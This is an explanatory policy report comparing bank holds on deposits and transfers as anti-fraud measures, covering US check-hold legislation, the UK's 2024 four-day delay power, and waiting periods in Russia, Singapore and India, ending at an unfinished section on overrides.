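In a letter of June 23, five days after Kim introduced the bill, Senator John Fetterman urged the Fed to shorten holds instead. He argued that the Fed had neglected its duty to do so, even though the Check 21 Act of 2003 let banks process checks electronically. In 2024, Aaron Klein petitioned the Fed and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which share responsibility for the deadlines, to act. The bureau's director agreed that it was time to act, but the Fed had not replied by the date of Fetterman's letter.

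The Fed refused an earlier request from lawmakers in 2007. Only about 20% of paid checks used the new electronic methods then, and American Banker reported that the Fed had concluded returns were not yet fast enough to justify a change. That reason is now out of date because banks usually exchange images of checks.

Longer holds cost the most for people who need each deposit to pay the next bill, and the overdraft exception can give these customers the longest holds. Suppose a worker with $100 in the bank deposits a $900 paycheck on Monday and has to pay $850 in rent on Thursday. Normally the money is available on Wednesday. Under the exception, the bank can hold it for another week if the worker had a negative balance on six days in the past six months. At 5% annual interest, the worker would lose about 86 cents in interest, but the landlord might also charge a $50 late fee, which the rules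 on overdraft fees don't cover.

Fetterman cites a survey in which 78% of Americans expected financial hardship if their next paycheck arrived a week late. But only 3% of Americans are paid by paper check, according to the same letter, so shorter check holds would help few of them get their wages sooner. Banks already have to make direct deposits available by the business day after they receive them, so most of any longer wait must come from earlier steps, such as the employer's payroll processing. Shorter holds would help more with other payments that people and small businesses receive by check.

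The letter also doesn't discuss fraud. Electronic processing lets a bank learn sooner that an account doesn't exist or has no money, which supports Fetterman's reading of the Act. But it doesn't help a company notice a washed check sooner. If the usual deadline were one day shorter, the victim in the fake-check example could have sent the $2,500 on Tuesday, before the other bank had finished checking. To judge how much fraud a shorter deadline would allow, the Fed would need to know how many bad checks now come back on each day after deposit.

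The original H.R. 9331 would have deleted the paragraph of the Act that requires the Fed to shorten holds, on which Fetterman's argument depends. The bill's supporters don't usually mention this deletion. The committee rewrote the section that contained it, and the summaries of the amended bill don't mention it, so it may no longer be in the bill.

Congress could combine a shorter deadline for ordinary checks with a longer hold for suspicious ones. Most depositors would get their money sooner, but the bank's fraud detection would matter more, because the money from any bad check it failed to flag would also become available sooner. Among honest depositors, the delay would fall mostly on those whose checks looked suspicious.

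The Missouri bankers proposed a partial remedy for those depositors. A bank that used the nine-day hold would have to offer an account option with interest-free advances of up to $5,000 for household expenses. But the bank could refuse advances to customers with poor credit, who may need them most.

Banks would have little financial reason to keep the new holds short, since depositors bear most of the cost of waiting. In July 2026, Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee endorsed H.R. 9331 in a report (Orrick, 2026). According to *GOP fraud plan* (Pape, 2026), they supported slower access to deposits but declined to make banks cover customers' losses from authorised scams. The limits in the amended bill would therefore be an important protection for depositors. The bill also directs the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to study banks' hold practices. But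 the study would be due up to nine months after regulators adopt the final rules, too late to help them decide how long the holds should be.

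## Holding outgoing transfers on suspicion: the United Kingdom's 2024 rules

H.R. 9331 would help American banks hold incoming money, while Britain's new rules cover outgoing transfers. Since October 30, 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed a bank that suspects a scam to delay its customer's transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the order. Previously, the bank had to pay or refuse by the end of the next business day, which HM Treasury considered too little time to investigate a complicated scam and "break the spell" of the fraudster.

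Banks can choose whether to use the power, and HM Treasury expected them to use it only when they would gain from doing so. They have more to gain now that they must refund most victims. There is little data on how often they use it.

### The conditions for a delay

A bank must first check that the payment is a sterling transfer within the United Kingdom that the customer has authorised. It can't use the power to hold international transfers, paper orders, or payments the payee initiates, such as card payments and direct debits. A bank and a larger business customer can also agree that the power won't apply to the customer's payments. Consumers, charities and the smallest businesses don't have this option. HM Treasury thought the smallest businesses were unlikely to have the bargaining power to negotiate this, and noted that they can be victims of fraud too.

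The bank then needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the order follows fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. If it suspects its own customer, for example of passing on stolen money from a mule account, it can't use this power and has to follow money-laundering law instead.

A bank must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order. From then on, it can delay the payment only to contact the payer or a relevant third party, such as the police or the payee's bank, and only for as long as that takes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British payment firms, states in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FG24/6, 2024) that a bank must pay as soon as it has established that it should, and can't wait until the fourth day as a matter of policy.

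The deadline for establishing suspicion is tight, but a bank has longer than the few seconds an instant transfer normally takes. The law already gave it until the end of the next business day to pay, even without suspicion, although its own terms may promise something faster. The bank can use that time to investigate the payment, but to hold it any longer it needs the new power and the grounds for suspicion that the power requires.

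### Unusual and suspicious payments

Almost everyone occasionally makes an unusual payment, such as a deposit on a house. The FCA points out that this is true even of customers with very stable habits, and that many others have erratic patterns for good reasons. An unusual payment is therefore a reason to ask questions, and the bank must judge from what it learns whether the payment is also suspicious. Reasonable grounds for suspicion require "an objective factual foundation", which is more than speculation but less than knowledge.

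Suppose a customer who rarely spends more than £300 at a time sends £9,000 to a new payee. The payment is unusual, but if another customer has reported the receiving account for fraud, the bank also has evidence pointing to fraud in this particular payment. The bank then probably has grounds to delay the transfer.

The FCA doesn't translate the test into a probability. On the illustrative costs used earlier, a bank should hold any payment with more than a 1.1% chance of fraud, but it is far from clear that a 1.1% chance amounts to reasonable grounds for suspicion. The FCA tells banks to consider both their software's assessments and the circumstances of the individual transaction. A bank that delayed every payment above its break-even point for several days might save money overall and still break the rules. It would be safer to use the software's score to choose which payments to examine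 on the first day, and to hold a payment longer only if the examination finds something specific.

### Why the FCA dropped its list of risk factors

The FCA originally planned to give banks more specific help. Its consultation draft, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024), listed factors that might make fraud more likely. One was a payment to a new payee that didn't fit the customer's normal spending in size or purpose. Others included a payee name that didn't match the account, evidence that the payee had quickly transferred earlier payments elsewhere, and a customer who wouldn't explain what checks they had made. The draft also described common types of fraud, including romance scams and "safe account" scams.

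Most respondents who commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They argued that it left out important types of fraud and would go out of date as criminals changed their methods. They also worried that a bank might feel obliged to delay any payment that showed one of the listed factors, which would make the power less discretionary. Many asked for general principles instead.

The FCA agreed and removed the risk factors and the fraud types. It now refers banks to current intelligence from sources such as the National Crime Agency and the fraud-prevention body Cifas. It also dropped a comparison with the threshold for suspicion in money-laundering guidance, because firms feared they would have to file a money-laundering report every time they delayed a payment. The FCA clarified that a bank must consider the test for delaying a payment separately from the test for suspecting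 money laundering.

The FCA was probably right to drop the list. Several of the factors, especially first payments to new payees, are common among honest payments, so a bank that treated any one of them as sufficient would have stopped many legitimate payments. Supporters still had reason to think the list would protect legitimate payments, since customers could have asked which factor their payment had triggered. Without a list, two banks can treat the same payment differently and both be within the rules.

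### The objections of open-banking firms

Open-banking firms let customers pay shops directly from their bank accounts. The firm sends the payment order to the customer's bank, which carries it out. If the bank delays the payment, the shop and the firm may not know why the money hasn't arrived.

Respondents to the FCA described how this could go wrong. A customer approves a payment and believes the purchase is complete. The shop receives nothing, assumes the customer has cancelled, and doesn't send the goods. Several days later the bank finishes its checks and the shop gets the money. While the bank is checking, the open-banking firm can't cancel the payment order and may have to wait four days to find out whether it succeeded.

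Some respondents wanted the FCA to exempt open-banking payments. Others wanted banks to notify the open-banking firm at the same time as the customer, to report how many payments they delayed through each channel, or to let the firm cancel an order it had already sent. Some respondents objected to compulsory notice, saying it would add to the pressure on banks, particularly small ones, during a short investigation, and could tip off a customer involved in the fraud.

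Open-banking firms got little of what they asked for. The FCA couldn't exempt a type of payment through guidance and had no power to change the rules on cancellation. It decided not to require notice, but said it would consider the issue in its wider work on open banking. The guidance tells banks to treat these payments like any others unless they have "objective and duly evidenced reasons" not to. Missing data is a poor reason for suspicion, since it is missing for honest payments too, but a bank might still cite it. One firm told Frontier Economics that banks see less data about a payment that starts in another company's app.

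### 72 extra hours or four business days

Official documents describe the maximum delay differently. The FCA gives it as four business days, while the Regulatory Policy Committee refers to "three additional business days". The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) describes a delay of up to 72 hours.

These figures differ mainly because they start from different points. HM Treasury explains that the ordinary deadline is the end of the first business day after the order, and the power extends it by up to 72 hours, to the end of the fourth business day. If a bank receives an order on a Monday, the ordinary deadline is the end of Tuesday, and 72 hours later is the end of Friday, the fourth business day after Monday.

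The two counts can give different deadlines over a weekend. The 2024 Regulations don't mention hours, so the limit depends on business days, and it isn't always clear which days count. In its general guide to the payment rules, the FCA defines a business day as any day on which the firm is open for business as required to carry out a payment. If customers can use Faster Payments online at any time, the FCA considers the bank open 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The FCA says this about incoming money, but the same term sets the limit on delays.

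Evening orders add another complication. Better Regulation's *Regulation 81 Receipt of payment orders* reproduces a rule that lets a bank set a cut-off towards the end of a business day and treat later orders as if they had arrived on the following business day. An order placed on the evening of Thursday, November 5, 2026, could therefore have any of these deadlines:

| How the bank counts | Deadline for establishing suspicion | Last day of the delay |
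|---|---|---|
| Open every day, order before any cut-off | Friday, November 6 | Monday, November 9 |
| Open Monday to Friday, order before any cut-off | Friday, November 6 | Wednesday, November 11 |
| Open Monday to Friday, order after the cut-off | Monday, November 9 | Thursday, November 12 |

The 72-hour description is wrong only when the extra time includes a weekend that the bank doesn't count as business days. For the bank in the second row, 72 hours from the end of Friday would run out on Monday, but the Regulations would allow it until Wednesday. A bank whose app accepts payments around the clock should plan to finish by Monday, because waiting until Wednesday relies on a definition of "business day" that the FCA appears to reject.

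### One suspected payment, day by day

In this invented example, a customer of an always-open bank uses its app at 7:30 p.m. on Thursday, November 5, to send £8,000 to a new payee. The customer believes the account belongs to an investment firm they found online.

On Thursday evening, the bank's software stops the transfer because the payee is new and the amount is far above the customer's usual spending. The payment is only unusual so far, but the bank has until the end of Friday under the ordinary deadline. The £8,000 stays in the customer's account. The FCA thinks customers should keep earning any interest on delayed money but shouldn't be able to spend it.

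On Friday morning, an analyst finds that someone else has reported the receiving account as part of a fake investment scheme. The bank now has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and can use the new power to hold the transfer. It records those grounds, as the FCA expects, and asks the payee's bank about the account.

The bank also has to notify the customer as soon as possible, and no later than the end of Friday. It must explain that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from the customer, perhaps a copy of the investment contract. The FCA thinks the notice should normally include the grounds for suspicion, even if the bank has no questions for the customer. The bank must leave out anything it would be unlawful to reveal, and it shouldn't notify a customer it now suspects of taking part in the fraud.

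The bank must form its suspicion and notify the customer by the same deadline. If that deadline is the end of Friday, an analyst who finds the report at 11 p.m. that day has an hour to tell the customer. If the analyst doesn't find it until Saturday, the bank can no longer hold the payment, because it should already have made or refused it.

Saturday and Sunday count towards the limit, even if nobody at the payee's bank is available to answer questions. The rules do not require that bank to reply. The FCA's draft said that banks should share information about delayed payments, but the final version only encourages it. Respondents had pointed out that banks had no legal framework or shared platform for exchanging this information when a customer submits a payment.

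Suppose the payee's bank replies on Saturday that the report concerned a different account with a similar number. If the customer's documents also check out, their bank must send the £8,000 that day and can't hold it until Monday in case something else turns up.

If the reply instead arrives on Monday and shows that the account belongs to a private individual who forwards every deposit within minutes, the bank will want to refuse the payment. It must tell the customer by the end of the day. It can also try to dissuade the customer from paying the same person through another bank. Respondents considered this a real risk when a victim has come to trust the fraudster.

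The hardest case is when Monday ends with no reply and the bank is as suspicious as it was on Friday but has no new evidence. When respondents asked what a bank should do then, the FCA answered that delaying a payment doesn't change the terms on which a bank can refuse it. According to the FCA's consultation draft, a bank can refuse when payment would be unlawful or when the account's terms allow it. Before relying on the power to delay payments, a bank should therefore check that its terms let it refuse those it still suspects. Otherwise it could hold £8,000 for four days and then have to send it to the suspected fraudster.

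The Regulatory Policy Committee noted that the government's impact assessment compared the proposal only with doing nothing, and would have been better if it had discussed limits other than four days. The limit may become easier to change. In July 2026, the government asked which payment rules it should move from legislation into the FCA's rulebook, where the regulator could change them itself.

### What the bank owes for the delay

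If the £8,000 payment was legitimate, the bank may owe the customer interest and charges, whether or not it sends the money. The FCA confirms that these include late-payment charges from a third party. If the customer was paying a credit card bill, and the card company added a £12 late fee and £20 in interest because of the delay, the bank would owe £32.

A customer who meant to buy shares on Friday and found on Monday that they had risen 2% couldn't claim the missed gain of £160, because the rule excludes lost opportunities. Payment firms had asked for explicit guidance on this, and the FCA rewrote the guidance to make clear how narrow the liability is. HM Treasury argues that the liability gives banks a reason to use the power carefully. It does when a hold could make a bill late, but it gives banks little reason to hurry when the customer would lose out in some other way.

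### Suspicion-based holds in other countries

Other countries have chosen very different triggers and limits:

| Rule | Trigger | Longest hold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, bank transfers | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | End of the fourth business day after the order | Optional, since October 2024 |
| United States, brokers | Reasonable belief that someone is financially exploiting an older or impaired client | 55 business days, if the firm meets the conditions for two extensions | Optional, since 2018; extended in 2022 |
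| Russia, listed payees | The payee is in the central bank's fraud database | Two days | Compulsory, since July 2024 |
| Russia, repeated confirmation | The customer has confirmed a suspicious transfer a second time | Six hours | From March 2027 |

In the United States, Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, covers clients aged 65 or over and younger adults whose impairments leave them unable to protect their own interests. A broker that reasonably believes someone is exploiting such a client can hold a withdrawal for 15 business days. As amended in 2022, the rule allows 10 more if the firm's internal review supports the belief, and another 30 if the firm has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The amendment also extended these holds to securities trades.

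People usually need money from an investment account less urgently than they need to pay rent, where an eleven-week delay would be intolerable. The longer limit also allows time for social services or a court to get involved, which may be necessary because the exploiter may be a relative or carer. However, the rule doesn't protect a 50-year-old victim of an investment scam unless they have a qualifying impairment.

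Russia's existing rule leaves banks much less discretion. Since July 25, 2024, a bank has had to suspend a transfer for two days if the payee appears in the central bank's database of actual and attempted fraud, even if the customer insists on paying. A bank that doesn't must refund the customer within 30 days, according to the Bank of Russia's *New methods to protect people against fraudulent transactions* (2024). A bank can apply this rule by looking up the payee, without judging whether the payment is suspicious. But the rule doesn't cover payments to a mule account that nobody has reported yet, which a British bank could hold on other evidence.

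Unusually, some figures have been published for this rule. Large banks were suspending about 300,000 transfers a month by early 2025, and 60% of clients avoided the fraudsters during the wait, according to the central bank's governor in Interfax's *Large banks freeze around 300,000 transfers monthly* (2025). If the hold stopped 60% of these frauds, it would be twice as effective as the hold in the illustrative calculation. But the figure is hard to interpret, because some clients who didn't go ahead may have abandoned a legitimate payment, and others may have paid the fraudster another way.

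Russia also has the kind of official list that the FCA rejected. *Об установлении признаков осуществления перевода денежных средств без добровольного согласия клиента*, an order from the central bank, Банк России, sets out the signs of fraud. It covers both payments made without the customer's consent and payments to which a deceived customer agreed. There have been 12 signs since January 2026, according to *В Госдуме рассказали о планах банков расширить критерии для блокировки переводов*, a report from the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. One applies when customers move at least 200,000 rubles between their own accounts at different banks through the country's fast payment system, then send the money to someone else within a day. Every bank can apply such a precise threshold in the same way, but a fraudster can stay below it by asking for 199,000 rubles.

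In June 2026, the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, passed a law that supplements the two-day hold with a shorter one. After a customer confirms a suspicious transfer a second time, the bank will be able to delay it for up to six hours while it contacts the customer and checks again, according to the lawyer Alexander Khaminsky in РИА Новости's *Назван новый срок, на который банки смогут задерживать переводы* (2026). Khaminsky warned that banks could apply the new hold fairly arbitrarily and inconvenience honest customers.

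The six-hour hold had not taken effect by early December 2026. According to the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, the law's provisions take effect in stages between September 2026 and January 2028. From 2027, banks will also have to reimburse customers when criminals use malware to break into their banking app and steal money. The Bank of Russia (2026) says that banks should check for malware with the customer's permission. If they find any, they should reject the transaction and suggest using a different device or visiting a branch. Rejection makes more sense than a delay because the device will still be infected six hours later.

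In its July 2026 consultation, the UK government noted that the EU had recently reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament and the member states must still formally adopt it before it becomes law, and banks normally get time to prepare before they have to comply. Britain inherited its next-business-day deadline from EU law and could extend it on its own only because it had left the EU.

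## Fixed waiting periods for new payees, new devices and large transfers

An event alone, such as setting up the banking app on a new phone, can trigger a cooling-off period, whereas Britain's four-day limit and Russia's two-day suspension depend on evidence about a particular payment or payee. Singapore's large banks use two cooling-off periods, of 12 and 24 hours. India's central bank proposed a one-hour wait in April 2026 but left it out of the draft rules it published in November.

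### Which trigger catches which fraud

When the event occurs, the bank's software blocks certain actions or queues the payment, and the bank notifies the customer. The customer can cancel a queued payment. Otherwise it goes through when the waiting period ends. Nobody at the bank has to review it, which avoids the cost of a check (k in the earlier formula). But without a reviewer, the customer usually has to notice the fraud.

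A waiting period for new devices is meant to catch account takeover, in which a criminal obtains a customer's login details and operates the account. The criminal often uses a different phone, and the customer never wanted the payments, so a notification and a wait of a few hours may be enough for the customer to stop them. The wait does little against APP fraud, because those victims usually pay from their own phones.

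Waiting periods for new payees target APP fraud, since few victims have paid the fraudster before. However, they delay only the first payment to each account. Romance scams typically involve several payments, so a large share of the money could leave after the wait ends. A fraudster can also start by asking for a small payment, or tell the victim to add the payee a day early.

A rapid outflow of money can be a sign of fraud, no matter who sends it or whether the payee is new. The drawback of holding payments only once their total reaches a threshold is that the bank lets earlier payments through.

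### Singapore's 12-hour wait after activating a token

A digital token is software in a bank's app that approves logins and payments, replacing a separate security device. In the phishing scams that Singapore's rules describe, a customer follows a link to a fake website and enters their banking credentials, which the scammer uses to take over the account. If the scammer also activates a token on another phone, they may no longer need the customer's help to approve payments.

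Banks in Singapore must impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a token, according to *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud*, an explainer from the broadcaster CNA. The requirement is part of a framework for sharing phishing losses that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, introduced in October 2024. During the wait, customers can't add payees, raise transfer limits or change contact details, among other things, according to *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a guide from the bank OCBC.

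A thief could add a payee to send money to a mule account, raise the limit to send more, and change the contact details to divert the bank's alerts. If a scammer activates a token at 10 p.m., the 12-hour wait lasts until 10 a.m., so the customer can read the alert in the morning and use the bank's kill switch to suspend access to the account. A six-hour wait would end at 4 a.m., while the customer was probably asleep.

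A waiting period for new devices probably causes honest customers little inconvenience. Most people rarely change phones, and OCBC's list of blocked activities doesn't include payments to existing payees.

The Reserve Bank of India says Singapore's 12-hour wait also applies when a customer resets important credentials or first pays a new payee. CNA and OCBC mention only the token. If the wait applies only to the token, a customer who adds a fraudster as a payee from their usual phone doesn't trigger it.

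### Singapore's 24-hour rule for large outflows

Since October 15, 2025, seven large retail banks in Singapore have applied a second rule to current and savings accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700). If a transfer, together with withdrawals over the previous 24 hours, would take out more than half of the balance, the bank holds that transfer and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). The association calls this "fraud surveillance", but crossing the threshold is enough to trigger it.

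The rule applies to payments through banking apps and websites, not to cash withdrawals at branches and ATMs. The bank exempts recurring payments and bills from organisations it recognises as billers. Banks can also hold or reject payments for other reasons under their existing fraud checks.

A customer who realises that a held payment is a scam can cancel it, and the money stays in the account. If the payment is genuine, the customer can wait for it to go through or, if it is urgent, verify it with the bank at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank. If the bank rejects a payment, the customer has to verify it and then send it again.

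The association calls the wait a "cognitive break" for victims who authorised the payment themselves. The wait can also help victims of account takeover, who may not know about the payment until the bank's alert arrives.

### Several transfers from one account

In a hypothetical case, a customer with S$80,000 believes a fraudster offering an investment. The bank compares the day's outflow with the balance as it stood before the first transfer, and holds payments instead of rejecting them.

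| Time on Monday | Payment | Outflow counted | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | S$15,000 to the fraudster | S$15,000 (19%) | Pays at once |
| 1 p.m. | S$20,000 to the fraudster | S$35,000 (44%) | Pays at once |
| 3 p.m. | S$10,000 to the fraudster | S$45,000 (56%) | Holds until 3 p.m. on Tuesday |
| 3:30 p.m. | S$60 to a friend for lunch | S$45,060 (56%) | Holds until 3:30 p.m. on Tuesday |
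| 4 p.m. | S$150 recurring electricity payment | Exempt | Pays at once |

If the customer recognises the scam on Monday evening and cancels the S$10,000 transfer, they still lose S$35,000. If they had sent S$45,000 in one transfer, the bank would have held all of it. The rule therefore works best against a single large payment, because a fraudster who splits the money can take up to half of the balance before the wait begins. The rule also delays the friend's S$60 by a day.

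Kelvin Law, an accounting professor at Nanyang Business School who spoke to CNA, expects people to transfer amounts just below the threshold, such as 49%. In the example, a 49% transfer would leave S$40,800, below the S$50,000 minimum. If the bank applies the minimum again the next day, the fraudster could then take the rest. The same would happen to any account that starts with less than about S$98,000.

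Larger accounts would take longer to empty. A fraudster who transferred 49% of the remaining balance each day would reduce S$200,000 to about S$26,500 in three days, and could take the rest on the fourth. The victim of an account takeover would have those three days to notice the bank's alerts, but an APP victim who still believes the fraudster's story might ignore them.

The S$50,000 minimum also leaves out people with smaller savings. Someone with S$40,000 could lose all of it in one transfer without triggering this rule, although the bank's other checks might still stop the payment. CNA's experts called for more data to judge whether S$50,000, 50% and 24 hours were the right choices.

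### Complaints about transfers to a customer's own accounts

Soon after the rule began, one reader of *The Straits Times* questioned why a bank should delay a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank, and another urged banks not to slow down genuine payments. Fintech News Singapore reported the joint reply from the Association of Banks in Singapore and MAS.

They said transfers between a customer's own accounts were not exempt because banks lack the information to confirm that an account elsewhere belongs to the same person, and because scammers have moved money through victims' own accounts before sending it on. They also said they were refining the measure to balance convenience and security.

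The second reason is stronger because better information wouldn't solve that problem. A victim with S$80,000 at one bank could move S$45,000 to their own empty account at another. That account would hold too little for the rule to cover, so the fraudster could have all S$45,000 sent on immediately. Russia's official signs of fraud include a similar pattern.

Still, honest customers bear any fees and charges that these delays cause, so the banks advise them to plan urgent payments, such as share purchases, in advance. British banks have to cover such charges when they hold a suspicious payment.

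OCBC doesn't let customers opt out, because the rule applies across the industry. But Law suggested that people who want more flexibility could keep up to S$50,000 in a separate account. This works as a partial opt-out, but it leaves that money without the rule's protection. Customers who want more protection can use a "money lock", which several banks offer. It blocks digital transfers from the savings they set aside, so even a series of 49% transfers couldn't reach that money.

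### India's proposed one-hour wait

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper of April 9, 2026 proposed a one-hour wait for transfers above ₹10,000 (about $108, according to Payment Expert, 2026). The paper called this "lagged credit" because the money would reach the recipient late. The wait would apply to payments by individuals, sole proprietors and partnerships, including those made through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's dominant instant payment system.

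Every payment above the threshold would wait an hour. During that hour, the payer's bank would provisionally debit the account, and the payer could cancel for any reason. If a payment looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm, but the payer could still choose to go ahead.

The proposal exempted recurring payments, checks and payments to merchants, which vetting and chargebacks already protect.

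The line between merchants and individuals isn't clear. Many small Indian shops use QR codes linked to personal savings accounts, so the system treats their sales as transfers between individuals. Outlook Business, summarising a report in *The Economic Times*, quoted a source who thought the delay could affect a limited number of these shops. Fraudsters might also start posing as merchants. Payment companies warned that fraud could move to exempt merchant payments, according to the stockbroker Angel One's summary of news reports, *Banks Support RBI Proposal for 1-Hour Digital Payment Delay* (2026).

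The Reserve Bank preferred to delay the payment at the payer's bank, where the victim decides to send the money and a pause might weaken the fraudster's influence.

Its argument for choosing one hour is weaker. The "golden hour" it cited depends on how quickly criminals move stolen money, whereas a wait before payment has to outlast the deception. Rajesh Bansal, a former chief executive of the central bank's innovation hub, makes this objection in *Don't Build Speed Bumps on India's Digital Expressway* (2026). Victims of investment scams and "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police and pressure the victim by phone or video, may be under the fraudster's influence for days or weeks, so an extra hour is unlikely to change their minds.

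Bansal would prefer banks to concentrate on mule accounts, with faster detection, a shared register of flagged accounts and penalties for banks that fail to check their customers properly. These measures could stop frauds that last for weeks, but they are compatible with a delay. A one-hour delay could help someone who sends money during a panicked phone call and realises the mistake after hanging up.

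### Whitelisting and its weakness

The Reserve Bank proposed letting customers skip the wait by whitelisting an urgent payment, a trusted payee or both. Someone who pays ₹20,000 in rent every month could whitelist the landlord once and pay instantly afterwards.

The Reserve Bank acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to use this option. A caller who can convince someone to transfer their savings can probably also convince them to approve an exception. The greatest weakness is whitelisting a single payment on the spot, because the victim approves the exception under the same pressure as the payment.

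One remedy would be to make new whitelist exceptions take effect only after 24 hours. Customers could still set them up ahead of regular payments, but a fraudster couldn't use one to get money immediately. Urgent payments to new payees would need another route, such as a call to the bank. The paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could change the "trusted person" who approves their large transfers, but no similar wait for whitelisting.

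### How many payments would have to wait

The proposal would have affected far more people than Singapore's rule. UPI handles 23.66 billion payments a month, and about 2% of them, or about 470 million, are above ₹10,000, according to Outlook Business. If none were exempt, an average of roughly 650,000 payments would be waiting at any moment.

Bankers told Rediff (*RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing*, 2026) that holding payments on this scale would require changes to the system's central software and much more storage. Payment technology firms would probably pass the cost on to banks, which already complain that they make no money from UPI.

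Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹22,931 crore (about ₹229 billion). About 45% of cases, or 1.26 million, involved payments above ₹10,000. That is about one reported fraud for every 4,500 of the roughly 5.7 billion UPI payments made above that amount each year. These larger frauds account for nearly all of the money stolen, so the expected fraud loss is about ₹40 per payment above ₹10,000.

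A senior banker told Rediff that the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced fraud by 20–30%. On these figures, that would save ₹8 to ₹12 per payment, or around 10 US cents. The wait would have to cost the average payer and the banks less than that. Many people wouldn't mind waiting an hour for a transfer to a relative, but someone paying a hospital deposit might value that hour at thousands of rupees.

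These estimates are very rough. The saving on each delayed transfer could be larger because the payment count includes exempt merchant payments, or smaller because the fraud figures include payments outside UPI. There is also no evidence that a one-hour wait would stop 20–30% of fraud.

Banks suggested raising the threshold to about ₹25,000. This would delay fewer payments and still cover most of the stolen money.

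### What happened after the consultation

The consultation closed on May 8, 2026. Bankers had broadly supported some delay, but many later favored a different design, according to Outlook Business. For unusual transfers, such as those made at 2 a.m. or sent to a newly opened account, the app would ask the customer to answer "Yes" or "No". "Yes" would send the money within seconds and "No" would cancel it. If the customer didn't answer, the payment would go through after an hour.

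Letting customers skip the one-hour wait by pressing "Yes" would inconvenience far fewer people than a compulsory wait, but it would remove most of the protection. A victim who trusts the fraudster would press "Yes", and so would a thief using the victim's phone. The wait would apply only to people who didn't respond.

The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs UPI, objected to the delay more generally. It argued that Indian users are used to fast payments and that a delay wouldn't prevent investment scams.

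On November 23, the Reserve Bank published draft rules without the one-hour wait. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft also left out a proposed annual ceiling on money entering some accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) also reports that the wait was dropped. Neither article gives the Reserve Bank's reason, but the cost of changing UPI and the objections to slowing it down are plausible explanations.

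The draft instead gives customers more control over their accounts. They could set limits for each payment, payee or day, turn off a payment channel at certain hours, and use a "stop switch" to block new payments. These controls could reduce losses, but the limits protect only customers who set them in advance, and the stop switch requires the customer to suspect something is wrong. Neither replaces an automatic waiting period for a victim who trusts the fraudster.

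Mithun MK reports in *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud* (2026) that comments are open until December 14, 2026, and that most of the rules would take effect on July 1, 2027. India currently has no plan to require the one-hour wait, though it could still return.

Indian policy seems to be moving towards holds based on suspicion. In September, the Reserve Bank proposed letting banks immediately hold fraud-linked money in suspected mule accounts, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). The Supreme Court has also pressed banks to temporarily suspend transfers that don't fit a customer's past behavior, according to the Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026).

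### Waits that banks or customers choose

In May 2024, Sweden's banking association announced a package that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusually large payments. According to the Reserve Bank of India, each bank designs its own measures, so it can adapt the wait to its customers, and fraudsters can't assume that every bank has the same threshold. But customers may find the differences confusing, and fraudsters can look for the bank with the weakest rules.

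Some British app-based banks let customers choose whether to have a delay on their payments. Payment Expert reports that Monzo and others have introduced a delay during which customers can cancel a payment. An optional delay inconveniences only the customers who ask for it, but the people most likely to turn it on may already be careful about fraud.

### Choosing the length, threshold and exceptions

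The rules in Singapore and the proposals in India make different compromises:

| Scheme | Length | Threshold | Opt-out or early release | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, new token | 12 hours | None | OCBC mentions neither | OCBC's examples of blocked activities don't include paying existing payees |
| Singapore, rapid outflow | 24 hours, or rejection | More than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 | No opt-out; early release after verification | Recurring payments, recognised billers and cash withdrawals |
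| India, April 2026 proposal | 1 hour | ₹10,000 | Whitelisting of payments or payees | Merchants, recurring payments and checks |
| India, banks' alternative | 1 hour if the customer doesn't answer | Unusual transfers | "Yes" releases the payment in seconds | Merchants |

A longer wait is easier to justify when fewer honest customers trigger it. Most people rarely activate a token or transfer half of a large balance, so Singapore can impose waits of 12 or 24 hours. India's threshold would have applied to ordinary payments such as rent, so a 24-hour wait would have been far more disruptive there.

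The choice of trigger also depends on which fraud is common. The Reserve Bank considers account takeover negligible in India, so copying Singapore's token rule would probably prevent little fraud there. A fixed threshold doesn't reflect what customers can afford to lose, but a threshold set as a share of the balance lets large transfers from large accounts through without a hold. Under Singapore's rule, a S$30,000 transfer from a S$50,000 account has to wait, while a S$400,000 transfer from a S$1 million account doesn't.

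Early release can undermine either design, depending on how the customer requests it. OCBC requires the customer to visit an ATM with a bank card and PIN, which a thief with only the online credentials can't do. On a joint account, the person who requested the payment has to release it. The ATM visit also gives an APP victim some time away from the screen, although the fraudster may stay on the phone. Allowing early release in the same app that sends the payment would be more convenient, but it would offer neither protection.

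## When the victim tells the bank to send the money anyway

An override is a customer's decision to send a payment despite a warning or hold. Banks have to allow overrides because most of the payments they stop are legitimate. Criminals know this and prepare their victims to ask for an override. In Singapore, victims sent the money themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

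### How criminals coach a victim through a hold

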